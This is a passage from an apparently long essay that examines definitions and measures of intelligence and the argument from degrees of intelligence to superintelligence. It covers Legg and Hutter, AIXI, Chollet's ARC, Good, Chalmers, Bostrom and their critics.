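Legg and Hutter's definition measures success on average, so an intelligent choice can turn out badly in a particular case. In another of their examples, a questioner points to twenty $10 notes one at a time and hands over each note if the player says "yes". The player doesn't know that the questioner will shoot anyone who says "yes" to the thirteenth. Legg and Hutter think "yes" is still the intelligent answer, and that someone not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might survive by luck.

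Some preference for simplicity is also unavoidable. If the weights of infinitely many environments have a finite sum, only finitely many can exceed any given level, so the weights must eventually become tiny as programs get longer. But for this to hold, the weight doesn't have to halve with each added bit, and any finite group of environments, including all those that any person or machine will ever meet, can be ranked in any order.

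Dominitz and Manski quote Tom Sterkenburg's recent defence of preferring simplicity, which does not assume that the truth is simple. He argues from statistical learning theory that a learner who chooses among a few simple rules is less likely to pick one that fits past data by luck and then fails on new data. This is a good reason for a learner to prefer simple rules, but it is not a basis for setting the formula's weights, which determine how much each environment counts in the test.

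A weighted average is also only one way to judge performance when the environment is unknown. Dominitz and Manski describe two others that need no weights.

- Maximin compares worst results. In the worked example, the generalist's worst reward is 0.7 and the specialist's is 0.
- Minimax regret compares how far each agent can fall behind the best available result. The generalist falls behind by at most 0.2, and the specialist by as much as 0.9.

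Both methods favour the generalist in either language, but neither can rank agents across all computable environments. Some environments give no reward whatever the agent does, so every agent's worst result is 0. For any predictable agent, some environment gives full reward for every opening move except the one that agent makes, so its greatest regret is 1. Dominitz and Manski would start instead from a realistic set of possible environments, and they suggest that intelligence, broadly, is the ability to specify such a set.

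### How efficiently a system learns

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet argues that high skill can be misleading about intelligence, because developers can produce it with built-in knowledge or enormous amounts of practice. OpenAI's Dota 2 program, for example, trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. Within days of its public release, players who were not champions found ways to beat it reliably.

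Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns prior knowledge and experience into new skills. If two systems start with similar knowledge and have the same amount of practice at unfamiliar tasks, the more intelligent one ends up more skilled. His measure also takes account of how different the test is from the practice:

generalisation difficulty = H(S | T) / H(S)

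S is the shortest program that does well enough in the test, and T is the shortest program that does perfectly during practice. H(S) is the length of S, and H(S | T) is the length of the shortest program that produces S when T is available. The difficulty is 0 if T also passes the test and approaches 1 if T is no help.

Chollet illustrates this with labelled numbers. In the training examples, −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true", and the shortest rule that fits both is that positive numbers are "true". The test number is −0.1, which is also "true", so the rule fails. A longer program that stores both examples and copies the label of the nearest one gets the answer right. So the simplest rule that fits past experience can leave a system badly prepared for something new.

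Legg and Hutter had rejected making efficient use of resources part of the definition of intelligence. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, they say, we wouldn't consider the rat more intelligent just because its brain was smaller. Their formula favours agents that learn quickly, since slow learners miss rewards, but it doesn't adjust for what an agent knew beforehand.

To test his idea, Chollet designed a set of grid puzzles called ARC. A solver sees a few examples of how one grid changes into another, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. The puzzles are meant to require only the knowledge of objects, agents with goals, small numbers and basic geometry that he believes is innate in humans. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), AI systems scored below 20 per cent until 2024. By September 2026 they had nearly mastered the original set. *PotARCin*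 (2026) examines whether a system that solves a puzzle has learned a rule it can reuse in closely related tasks.

The latest version consists of games whose goal the player must discover by exploring. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that a system's score for a level depends on how many actions it needs compared with a strong human player. If the human needs 10 actions and the system needs 100, the system scores (10/100)², or 1 per cent. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) expresses the hope that this will allow the first formal comparison of learning efficiency in humans and AI. The score is only a partial version of Chollet's measure, because it counts actions in the game but not what the system learned in training.

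A system can score higher than the human baseline, but its score for each level of a game cannot exceed 115 per cent. A system that needs half as many actions as the human therefore scores the same as one that needs a tenth as many. The test can show that a system learns these games faster than people do, but it gives little information about how much faster.

Chollet rejects a single absolute scale for all minds and ties every measurement to a chosen range of tasks. He still thinks intelligence could exceed ours. A system might learn more efficiently than we do, since there is no reason to assume that human efficiency is the maximum. It might also handle a wider range of tasks. People can hardly solve puzzles in four dimensions, for example. They are very good at finding the shortest route through a few points on a page, but at finding the longest route they do worse than one of the simplest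 possible rules.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about this definition, grants that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that the ordinary idea of intelligence reduces to it. Chen objects more specifically that the definition seems to imply that people become less intelligent as they grow up, since children learn some things better than adults do. Chen also misreads Chollet as assuming unlimited data. Chollet warns that developers can produce skill simply by supplying unlimited data, and he wants any measure of intelligence to control for this.

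### Prediction and benefit

Chen judges definitions by four criteria taken from Carnap: closeness to ordinary usage, exactness, usefulness to science and simplicity. Chen thinks Legg and Hutter's definition is too broad by the first criterion, because it would count viruses that infect several species and tardigrades that survive freezing. This objection works better against defining intelligence as adaptation than against the formula, which measures how well an agent chooses actions that bring reward. Surviving the cold may involve no choice. Chen's stronger objection is that nobody can test an agent in every environment, so any real test will be biased towards the ones it includes.

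Chen suggests testing both parts of the predict-and-benefit definition in simulated worlds where people and machines receive the same information. In one, the subject has to dry some laundry. The tester measures prediction by asking when it would be best to hang the clothes out and bring them in, and measures benefit by checking how wet they are at the end.

People who predict equally well can differ in how much they benefit from their predictions. Chen imagines two people who both foresee a good olive harvest. One uses less oil until the price falls, while the other reserves olive presses cheaply and makes a fortune by renting them out. Chen counts the second person as more intelligent. But the proposal has no rule for combining prediction and benefit into one number, so it cannot always rank a better forecaster against someone who benefits more from poorer forecasts. A machine could exceed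 humans at predicting, at benefiting from predictions, or at both.

### The highest possible score

An imaginary agent called AIXI, which Hutter had defined earlier, gets the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's formula. At each step, AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its experience so far, giving more weight to the simpler ones. It works through all the possible futures and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, because it needs the exact value of K. Even if K were computable, there would be far too many futures to consider.

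AIXI has the highest score only in the language it was designed for. Leike and Hutter show that another language can put 99.9 per cent of the weight on an environment that gives no reward after AIXI's first move and full reward after any other. AIXI then scores no more than 0.001, while any agent that makes a different first move scores at least 0.999.

Leike and Hutter prove that if the language stays the same, no computable agent can equal AIXI, but computable agents can come arbitrarily close to it. Their version of the formula gives later rewards less and less weight, so an agent that copies AIXI's first moves from a long enough stored table loses almost nothing, whatever it does afterwards.

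This implies that if human behaviour is computable, every human scores less than AIXI, and a long enough table scores somewhere in between. On this measure, the premise that humans are not at the top of what is possible follows from a proof and doesn't depend on comparisons with animals or angels.

But the proof does not show that anyone could build such an agent. If the agent could receive ten different signals at each step, a table covering 100 steps would need about 10¹⁰⁰ entries, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. No general procedure can fill in the table either, because AIXI's choices are uncomputable. Legg and Hutter mention that an undiscovered theorem might limit how high feasible machines can score.

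Legg and Hutter don't know how high people would score either. Human brains specialise in processing information from human senses, and they suggest that in complex, unfamiliar environments people may not do much better than some learning algorithms. If so, a machine could overtake us on this scale without being better at law, strategy or most of the other things that Bostrom's definition of superintelligence covers.

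The stored table comes close to the maximum on Legg and Hutter's scale, but it would also get a very different result on Chollet's measure, because it has all its answers from the start and learns nothing. Chollet says such a program is no more intelligent than the ink and paper of a written proof.

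## The argument from degrees of intelligence to minds above ours

Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI scores higher than any human on one measure of intelligence, but nobody could build it. The argument that persuades most people who expect superintelligence starts from existing minds. Mice, chimpanzees and people differ in intelligence, people are probably not as intelligent as a mind can be, and engineers may be able to build minds more intelligent than any that evolved.

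### Good's argument and its premises

I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing as a wartime codebreaker, set out the core of the argument in 1965. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, he imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Good called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make". He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before 2000, according to organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*. No one did, but his argument doesn't depend on the date.

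The philosopher David Chalmers set out Good's reasoning as explicit premises in *The Singularity* (2010). He calls a machine "AI+" if it is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++", or superintelligence, if it is at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* added a detailed case for the advantages of machines. In his 2015 review of the book, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel wrote that Yudkowsky had already expressed nearly all of its core ideas more informally.

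Together, these writers' arguments amount to the following.

1. Intelligence comes in degrees, and mice, people and machines can all have more or less of it.
2. The scale continues well beyond the most intelligent human.
3. People can build a machine about as intelligent as a person.
4. They can then improve their method until it produces a machine more intelligent than any person.
5. A more intelligent machine is better at designing intelligent machines, so each generation can produce a more intelligent one.
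6. So, unless something intervenes, there will be machines far more intelligent than any person.

| Premise | Does the graded view supply it? | Main support |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Degrees | Yes | Comparisons between animals, people and machines |
| 2. Room above us | No | The way human brains evolved, and their physical limits |
| 3. Human-level machines | No | Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight |
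| 4. Better methods | No | Engineers usually improve on their first working design |
| 5. Self-amplification | No | Design is itself an intellectual activity |

The later premises make sense only on the graded view, since "more intelligent than any person" means little unless intelligence comes in degrees. But the premises could still be false even if it does. Chalmers also assumes at first that one measure can rank all systems, which critics deny on the grounds that intelligence has many dimensions.

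### Yudkowsky's line

In his 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model*, on the site Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky says that people usually picture intelligence as a line from the "village idiot" to Einstein. He draws a longer line that has a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all near the left end and extends far to the right. Miles Brundage notes in *Taking superintelligence seriously* (2015) that Bostrom adopted the comparison, suggesting that the village idiot is probably closer to Einstein than Einstein is to a superintelligence.

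Yudkowsky puts the two people so close together because their brains have the same parts, including a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum. But chimpanzees have all three parts too, and small differences in design can make large differences in ability, as Bostrom himself says when he compares human brains with those of other apes. The similarity of two brains is therefore a poor guide to how far apart their owners belong on a scale of intelligence.

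When the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the diagram in 2006, he objected that Einstein should be far to the right. He may have been thinking of what people achieve, while Yudkowsky was thinking of how their brains are built. Like Romanes's fifty levels, the line has no unit, so nobody can say which of them placed Einstein correctly.

The empty part of the line, above Einstein, matters more to the argument. Yudkowsky fills it with planet-sized computers and galactic minds from science fiction, and admits that fiction is not evidence. His drawing makes a mind far above Einstein's easy to picture, but it is not a reason to believe that such a mind is possible.

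Yudkowsky has since agreed that he underestimated the distance between the village idiot and Einstein, because AI systems took longer to cross it than he expected. His concession concerns only how long that took, so it leaves open how far intelligence could exceed Einstein's.

### What evolution shows

Chalmers argues that evolution produced human intelligence mechanically and without foresight. People have foresight, so they should be able to produce intelligence too, and much faster. The roboticist Hans Moravec made a similar comparison with flight, which birds, bats and insects showed was possible for heavier-than-air bodies long before anyone built an aeroplane.

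This argument combines the claim that a mindless process can produce human-level intelligence with the claim that such a process is likely to succeed. The evidence for the first is much better, because a single example is enough to show that something is possible but not that it is likely.

Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom explain why in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012). Intelligence might evolve on most planets with life, or on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. In both cases, everyone who wonders about it lives on a planet where it did evolve. If E is an observer's discovery that intelligence evolved on their own planet, then

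P(E | easy) = P(E | hard) = 1,

and E cannot favour either hypothesis. Locke's unbroken series of species failed the same test.

Shulman and Bostrom consider two replies. One relies on the Self-Indication Assumption, a disputed rule under which, roughly, your own existence is evidence for theories on which more observers exist. There would be more observers if intelligence evolved easily, so the rule favours easy evolution. Some people object that it does so with almost no evidence from the history of life.

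The other reply uses details of that history, such as the problem-solving of crows. Observers must find that their own ancestors became intelligent, but they need not find that unrelated animals did, so crows are better evidence than we are that such abilities are not extremely hard to evolve. But crows are evidence only about the evolutionary steps they have taken, and a later step towards human intelligence could still have been very unlikely. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the record rules out many, but not all, of the ways intelligence might be extremely hard to evolve. They still think the evolutionary argument should make people somewhat more confident that human-level AI is feasible.

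Even if evolution was extraordinarily lucky, engineers might not need the same luck, because they can study the brains it produced. A more basic objection is that evolution may not have produced human intelligence by itself. Wallace thought it had help, and anyone who agrees can reject the argument at its first step.

Shulman and Bostrom also estimate what it would cost to repeat evolution on a computer. They put the number of neurons in all living animals at about 10²⁵, roughly a tenth of them in insects. Simulating a billion years of their activity in a single year, with very detailed models of each neuron, would take

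10²⁵ neurons × 10⁹ × 10¹⁰ operations per second per neuron = 10⁴⁴ operations per second.

Shulman and Bostrom give 10³¹ as the figure for much simpler models, although the inputs they list seem to imply about 10³⁴. The fastest supercomputer of the time reached 10¹⁶. Computers were then becoming ten times as powerful about every 6.7 years, so a century of progress at that rate would have reached only the bottom of the range. Engineers could avoid much of evolution's waste, such as the continual contest between parasites and immune systems, but Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether this would reduce the computation needed by a factor of 10⁵, 10¹⁰ or 10²⁵.

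Developers built capable AI systems without having to repeat evolution. They trained neural networks on human writing and on problems with checkable answers, and the resulting systems now match or beat experts at many intellectual tasks. These systems are more direct evidence for the third premise than anything in the fossil record.

Evolution's success still doesn't show that anything can exceed human intelligence. To argue for that, Chalmers relies on what he calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Sexual reproduction makes human-level minds, but it isn't extendible because people can't easily improve it to make more intelligent ones. Copying a brain into a computer isn't extendible either, since a perfect copy is only as intelligent as the original. Machine learning is a better candidate, because developers can improve the learning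 procedure or let it run for longer.

### Whether humans are near the minimum

According to Brundage's summary, Bostrom thinks we are the dumbest animals capable of building a global community. The idea is that evolution raises intelligence gradually, so the first species able to start a technological civilisation would be barely intelligent enough to do so. Technology then develops in a few thousand years, which leaves little time for brains to evolve further.

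But our species existed for nearly 300,000 years before anyone farmed. If a lack of intelligence had been the only obstacle, farming should have begun soon after people became intelligent enough. Perhaps they also needed a steadier climate, larger populations or more accumulated knowledge, in which case they may have been well above the minimum intelligence required for a long time. And even if we are near the minimum for civilisation, that alone doesn't tell us how intelligent a mind can be.

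The brain's weaknesses are better evidence that minds more intelligent than ours are possible. Yudkowsky points out that a person needs full concentration, and trillions of synapses, to multiply two three-digit numbers without paper. He guesses that our brains evolved for hunting and for arguing over who gets the meat, and compares Einstein's work in physics to building the fastest car made entirely of jelly. A brain with that history would be very unlikely to be as good at physics as any brain could be.

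The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, whom Brundage quotes, is more doubtful. He suggests that AI could hit a "wall" of exponentially growing complexity, and that human intelligence may face the same one. Suppose that each extra move a chess player looks ahead doubles the number of positions to examine. A machine a million times as fast could then see only about 20 moves further, because 2²⁰ is roughly a million. Bengio adds that the wall could explain why whales and elephants, which have larger brains than ours, are not superintelligent.

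Exponential difficulty is a good reason to expect diminishing returns from more computing power, but it doesn't explain why the limit would be at the human level. A better method can sometimes avoid the exponential search. The elephant example is also weak, because an elephant's cerebral cortex has far fewer neurons than a person's.

### Brains and chips

Machines are also free of some of the brain's physical limits. Most of the figures for this comparison come from a passage of Bostrom's book that appears in AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*.

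| | Human brain | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Peak rate of components | About 200 per second | About 2 billion per second |
| Speed of signals | Up to 120 metres per second | Up to 300 million metres per second |
| Largest size if a signal must cross and return in 10 milliseconds | 0.11 cubic metres | 6.1 × 10¹⁷ cubic metres |
| Number of components | Just under 100 billion neurons | No limit set by a skull |
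| Items held in working memory | Four or five | Expandable |
| Power | 20 watts | 700 watts for one H100 chip |

The size limit follows from the speed of signals. In 5 milliseconds, half the time allowed, a nerve signal travels 0.6 metres, so the brain would have to fit inside a sphere 0.6 metres across. The equivalent machine could be as large as a dwarf planet. But a human brain occupies about 0.0014 cubic metres, far below its limit. The skull and energy supply restrict its size much more than slow nerves do.

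The ten-million-fold speed advantage of machines over brains in the first row of the table is misleading. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* explains that one tick of a chip's clock does very little useful work. For each token (a word or part of one), a large language model has to carry out about 200 matrix multiplications in sequence, each taking about 100 microseconds if it uses the chip efficiently. That comes to 20 milliseconds per token, or 50 tokens per second, which is not far above human reading speed.

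Specialised chips now run well above 50 tokens per second, but the point about clock speed still holds. The reply in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is about what physics allows, not what current systems do. A machine could think 10,000 times as fast as a person even if it needed 1,000 transistor operations in a row to do the work of one nerve impulse. Both calculations can be right because today's chips are far from the best possible design for running a mind.

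The brain still uses energy more efficiently than computer chips do. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* estimates that the brain does about as much computing as an H100 on one thirty-fifth of the power. A data centre makes up for this by using far more energy than any animal could get from food.

People are also slow, and nobody has explained why. Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate that human behaviour conveys only about 10 bits of information per second, while the senses take in about a billion. If this limit comes from the way brains evolved, a machine could avoid it. But until someone finds the cause, it is hard to rule out that any mind doing the same kind of thinking would have a similar limit.

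Bostrom's list also includes the advantages of software. Developers can alter a program and test the result within hours, which they can't do with a living brain. They can copy a trained system as often as their hardware allows, whereas every human expert has to learn from birth. These advantages don't depend on the graded view, so someone who thinks humans differ from animals in kind could accept them all.

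### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

Bostrom distinguishes three forms a superintelligence could take. Katja Grace summarises them in *Superintelligence 5* (2014), part of a reading guide to his book.

A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, only much faster. *From HLAI to Superintelligence* quotes Bostrom's example of a human brain copied into fast hardware. The copy could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon at 10,000 times normal speed, and do a thousand years of intellectual work in a working day at a million times.

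A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing mind or organisation. It does best on work its members can divide up, and gains less on tasks like Grace's example of finding a fact on the internet. Someone who thinks and acts ten times as fast would find the fact in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching separately would be only a little quicker than one.

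A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly more intelligent in some other way, so it can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot do at all. Bostrom supports the idea by comparing humans with other animals, and people who have a particular mental ability with people who lack it.

Only quality superintelligence relies on the view that intelligence comes in degrees. Speed and collective superintelligence need a machine that can do what one person does, run on faster hardware or copied many times. Someone who rejects every comparison between humans and animals could still be alarmed by a million tireless copies of a good engineer. Chalmers, however, doesn't count extra speed alone as extra intelligence.

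Quality superintelligence requires better kinds of thinking, not just more of the kind we have. Bostrom's comparison with animals makes this plausible, but it doesn't show whether the superior mind would have much more of an ability we share or an ability we lack altogether. The second would be a difference in kind, which the graded view was supposed to avoid. Some philosophers argue that humans can already understand anything that can be understood, and that no such higher ability exists.

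Bostrom thinks each form of superintelligence could eventually create the others. For example, a fast enough team of human-like minds might discover how to build a better mind. If he is right, the case for superintelligence can begin without assuming that intelligence comes in degrees, although only the quality form resembles the angels that Aquinas ranked above us.

### Chimpanzees, culture and tools

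People often explain superintelligence by saying that it would be to us as we are to chimpanzees. The writer Magnus Vinding calls this analogy deceptive because, in his view, humans owe much of their lead to culture, including language, tools and knowledge built up over thousands of generations. Brains did not grow between the Stone Age and the moon landings, so most of the difference between a spear and a rocket must have another cause. If so, we cannot use the gap between human and chimpanzee achievements to predict what a better brain would add.

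Defenders of the analogy can reply that chimpanzees have never developed a culture like ours, even when given the chance to learn it. In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg began raising a young chimpanzee, Gua, alongside their baby son. Gua did better than the boy at some practical tasks but never learned to talk. Bostrom also points out that isolated bands of hunter-gatherers have greater abilities than apes, even though they are not part of a large civilisation. Something about the human brain therefore makes our kind of culture possible.

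Vinding can accept this. If a modest difference in brains allowed culture to begin, and culture then produced most of the human advantage over apes, the same thing can't happen again in the same way, because a new machine would start with human culture already available to it. It might build on that culture much faster than we do, but we can't estimate how much faster from the history of apes and humans.

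Vinding makes a related point about tools in *When Machines Improve Machines* and an accompanying essay. If everyone woke up tomorrow with an IQ of 200, cars would go no faster and power stations would produce no more electricity. People could improve these technologies more quickly, but many machines already reach 15 to 40 per cent of the maximum efficiency physics allows, so engineers could double their efficiency only once or twice more. He accuses writers on superintelligence of equating mental ability with the ability to achieve goals.

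This is a strong objection to the claim that a cleverer machine would automatically be able to do whatever it wanted, but it doesn't count against the existence of such machines. A brilliant prisoner may achieve less than a dull king and still be more intelligent.

### Three meanings of "intelligence"

In *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* (2018), James Fodor accuses Bostrom of using "intelligence" in three senses:

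- the ability to do most or all of the mental tasks that humans do
- a single measurable quantity, something like IQ
- skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends.

According to Fodor, Bostrom's case for an intelligence explosion changes from one sense to another partway through. A superintelligence would be better than people at designing AI because AI design is one of the many tasks that humans do, which is the first sense. But Bostrom then treats the growth of intelligence as a single number:

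rate of growth = effort applied ÷ difficulty of improvement.

If the effort put into improving a machine's intelligence, I, is proportional to I, and the difficulty of improving it stays the same, then dI/dt = kI, and intelligence grows exponentially. Fodor objects that a collection of separate abilities has no single I to put into the equation. If intelligence is instead one quantity like IQ, a machine could have a lot of it and still be bad at designing AI.

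Chalmers offered a way round this problem four years before Bostrom's book appeared. He replaces "intelligence" with some ability G that helps a system create other systems with more G. Programming could be such an ability, since a better programmer might write a program that is better at programming than its author. If G grows by 10 per cent each generation, then after 49 generations it will be more than 100 times its original level (1.1⁴⁹ ≈ 107).

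Chalmers then needs a link between G and the abilities people care about, such as scientific reasoning. The link can be indirect. The engineers who built Deep Blue could not have beaten Garry Kasparov at chess, but they were skilled enough at designing machines to build one that could.

This answers Fodor's charge as it applies to the intelligence explosion, since the argument no longer needs a single quantity called intelligence. It also narrows the conclusion, because a machine could become extraordinarily good at programming and whatever depends on it without improving much at anything else. Chalmers calls it a substantive open question how far other abilities depend on programming.

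Fodor thinks Bostrom uses the third sense mainly to argue that a highly intelligent machine could have almost any goal. That argument concerns what goals a superintelligence would have, not whether one is possible.

### Locke's argument without Locke's God

Locke and Good both reasoned from minds at or below the human level to minds above it. Locke assumed that a generous creator would fill every rank, so he thought higher beings probably already exist. Good concluded only that higher minds could come to exist, because designers could make a better machine that could then replace them as designers.

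Evolution and engineering can replace only part of Locke's premise. Both produce minds at different levels of intelligence, and there is no known reason for them to stop at ours, but neither guarantees that higher minds will exist. Engineers can fail, run out of money or decide to stop.

Some futurists again treat minds above ours as guaranteed. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes how the inventor Ray Kurzweil traces one exponential growth of order from the Big Bang to human technology and beyond. He says individual technologies level off, but each gives way to a better one, so the overall curve keeps rising. He calls the coming merger of human and machine intelligence our "destiny", and he answered "Not yet" when a documentary maker asked him whether God exists.

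Kurzweil's argument relies on his law in the same way that Locke's relied on God's generosity, and the law is about as hard to test. Bostrom's version is more cautious. Fisher and Severini note that he expects radical change only if technological trends continue and superintelligence is feasible, both of which he thinks likely but not certain. They suspect that a belief in inevitable progress still affects how he describes history.

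### How quickly machines could get there

Minds far above ours might be possible and still take centuries to build. The first four premises can be true even if the fifth is false, because people could slowly keep making better machines themselves. Good's intelligence explosion depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, the claim that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

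Chalmers considers this the most promising place to attack the argument. Suppose that the first improvement is 10 per cent, the next 5 per cent, the next 2.5 per cent and so on. The total is then

1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 × … ≈ 1.21,

so intelligence never rises more than about 21 per cent above its starting point, however many generations follow. With a steady 10 per cent it would grow without limit. Chalmers finds steady or rising returns more plausible, because small differences between human designers seem to lead to large differences in what they design. His example is Turing, who helped to invent the computer, while an average person invents nothing of importance. But Turing also worked at a time when the computer was ready to be invented, and later designers may face harder problems.

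Faster hardware could shorten the intervals between generations. In a scenario that Chalmers takes from Yudkowsky, machines as capable as people double their own speed after two years. The next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and so on. Infinitely many of these intervals add up to only four years. Physical limits would end the process long before that, but perhaps not before the machines were much faster than people.

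Critics expect other obstacles to slow self-improvement. The software engineer Ramez Naam, whom Vinding quotes at length, points out that Intel has used its own chips to design better ones for decades, yet its growth has slowed. Vinding adds that even with a million times as many programmers, hardware and energy would soon limit progress. According to Brundage, the economist Robin Hanson argues that intelligence consists of many useful mental modules, so no single project could improve it much faster than the rest of the world could.

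Grace, whose analysis Brundage also cites, found surprisingly little evidence of a strong link between funding for a technology and how fast it then improves. Extra effort from machines might also fail to speed up progress much. An AI system that chooses experiments better than people would save only the computing power that experiments use, and training the next model would still take chips and electricity.

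## Whether there is a single scale to extend

Good's argument and Yudkowsky's line work only if minds can be ranked on a single scale, so that a machine could pass humans and keep going. Some critics accept that intelligence evolved and comes in degrees but deny that one scale can rank all minds. If minds differ along many dimensions, "more intelligent than any human" may not describe a position that anything could reach.

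### Kelly's missing ladder

The technology writer Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, brought this objection to a wide audience with *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), on his blog The Technium. He argues that there is no ladder of intelligence and that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase. People, he says, picture intelligence like loudness, with a small animal at the quiet end and a genius at the loud end, and imagine turning the volume up. He rejects a ladder of evolution too, because every living species has had the same three billion years of successful reproduction, so cockroaches are as highly evolved as humans. Hodos and Campbell had criticised animal psychologists on similar grounds.

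Kelly's inference from evolution to intelligence is weak. Equally evolved species can still be ranked on a single scale, as whales and squirrels can be by weight. He argues better when he challenges readers to rank eight animals, including an octopus, a squirrel, a parrot and a gorilla, by intelligence. Nobody has a measure that would do it, and a squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could.

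Kelly has since become less certain. In August 2026 he wrote in *Without a theory of intelligence* that we don't know whether intelligence is one thing or several, or how to measure it. He compares AI developers to the engineers who spent decades improving steam engines by trial and error because they had no theory of heat. He hopes that experiments on artificial minds will produce a theory of intelligence, though he allows that there may not be one. His uncertainty undermines his earlier claim that "smarter than humans" is meaningless, because that claim depends on intelligence having more than one dimension.

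The history of heat also shows how a theory might settle whether intelligence has a single scale. People long confused heat with temperature, until Joseph Black showed in the 1760s that melting ice absorbs heat without getting warmer. The question "How hot is it?" had mixed the two, and temperature ranks any two objects on a single scale. A theory of intelligence might similarly distinguish several things the word covers, and either one of them would have a single scale or none would.

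### Model X and Model Y

Chilson and Schwitzgebel make the objection more carefully. They argue against what they call the linear model, on which all intelligent beings can be ranked, at least roughly, from less to more intelligent. The model implies nothing about how fast intelligence grows, but a graph of an intelligence explosion, however steep, needs an axis for intelligence. On the usual version of the model, AI starts as narrow AI, which may be excellent at chess and useless at everything else. It then becomes artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which is about as capable as a person at most mental tasks, and finally superintelligence.

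Critics of the human benchmark complain that it keeps moving, since people regarded chess as a high point of human intellect until a machine mastered it. The benchmark also favours one species. A language model is helpless on a server in the desert with no power, but we don't conclude that people lack general intelligence just because they are helpless on the sea floor.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel's main argument is about how to weight different mental tasks. To build a single scale, you would sort tasks into types, decide how much each type counts, measure how well a system does at each, and combine the results into one number, perhaps with a penalty for complete incompetence at something important. If Model X gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, they say, there will always be a Model Y, about equally plausible, that gives a very different figure. No definitive catalogue of goals and environments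 exists, so nothing makes X right and Y wrong. Legg and Hutter's formula had the same problem, because its rankings changed with the language used to measure complexity.

The best reply is Spearman's 1904 discovery that a child's score on one mental test was a fair guide to the same child's scores on the rest. Psychologists have found the same pattern ever since. If abilities rise and fall together, the choice of weights matters little, since most weightings produce nearly the same ranking. The essay newsletter Notes from the Circus takes this reply seriously but denies that the pattern reveals a single quantity. In 2006 Han van der Maas and colleagues showed that separate abilities would also be correlated if each helped the others develop, as a large vocabulary helps a child learn from books.

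Whether abilities remain correlated across different kinds of mind matters much more for ranking them than why abilities are correlated. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that the correlations behind IQ come from one species. They may not hold for machines, since a pocket calculator does arithmetic better than any mathematician but can do nothing else.

### Crane on "intelligent" as an evaluation

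The philosopher Tim Crane doubts that intelligence is something we can measure, in one dimension or many. He told Arnold, in *There Is No Scale of Intelligence* (2026), that it has no hidden nature for scientists to discover. In his view, we are evaluating a thought or an action when we call it intelligent, much as we are when we call it moral or rational, and someone who thinks unintelligently is still thinking.

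Judgements of intelligence depend heavily on context. A person who is poor at mathematics may understand other people unusually well, and we call that emotional intelligence without supposing that it has a deep psychological nature. According to Crane, psychologists who use the word only for what IQ tests measure have simply stipulated a narrow meaning. He therefore denies that people, machines and animals could be placed on a single scale, with a bacterium at the bottom and David Chalmers at the top. He thinks that without such a scale, there is no such thing as Bostrom's superintelligence.

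Crane may well be right about how we use the word, but evaluations often allow comparison. "Healthy" is a term of evaluation too, and there is no agreed way to weigh a bad back against asthma. Yet a man with both is less healthy than he would be with the asthma alone. So if "intelligent" is a term of evaluation, some pairs of minds may be impossible to rank and others easy.

### Ranking without weights

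The computer scientist Ed Felten used this kind of comparison to answer Kelly in *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, on Princeton's CITP Blog. Playing centre field in baseball requires running, throwing, accurate hitting and several other skills. Every major-league centre fielder is far better than Felten at all of them, so each dominates him and is the better player overall.

Numbers show how far it goes. Suppose there are three domains with scores out of 10, and a human scores (5, 5, 5). Machine A scores (9, 9, 2) and Machine B scores (9, 9, 6). If the third domain gets a share w of the total weight and the other two divide the rest, Machine A's average is

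9(1 − w) + 2w = 9 − 7w,

which is higher than the human's 5 only when w is less than 4/7.

| Way of combining the scores | Human | Machine A | Machine B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, equal weights | 5 | 6.7 | 8 |
| Average, third domain worth 60% | 5 | 4.8 | 7.2 |
| Harmonic mean, which punishes weak spots | 5 | 4.2 | 7.7 |
| Lowest score only | 5 | 2 | 6 |

Machine A ranks above or below the human depending on the method, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel would expect, and their argument shows that this rank is arbitrary. It doesn't show the same for Machine B, because B scores above the human on every row and its weighted average can never fall below 6.

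Dominance also depends only on the order of the scores within each domain. Notes from the Circus compares IQ with the Mohs scale, which ranks minerals by which ones can scratch others. Corundum is one step above topaz and about twice as hard, while diamond is one step above corundum and about four times as hard, so a step is not a fixed increase in hardness. If scores in the third domain are like this, we could relabel 5 as 20 and 6 as 24 without changing anyone's rank. The human's average would then be 10, well above Machine A's 6.7. But Machine B would still be ahead of the human in all three domains, as it would under any relabelling that keeps the order. Bostrom's definition requires slightly more than order, because "greatly exceeds" implies some idea of distance within each domain, such as how often one player beats another.

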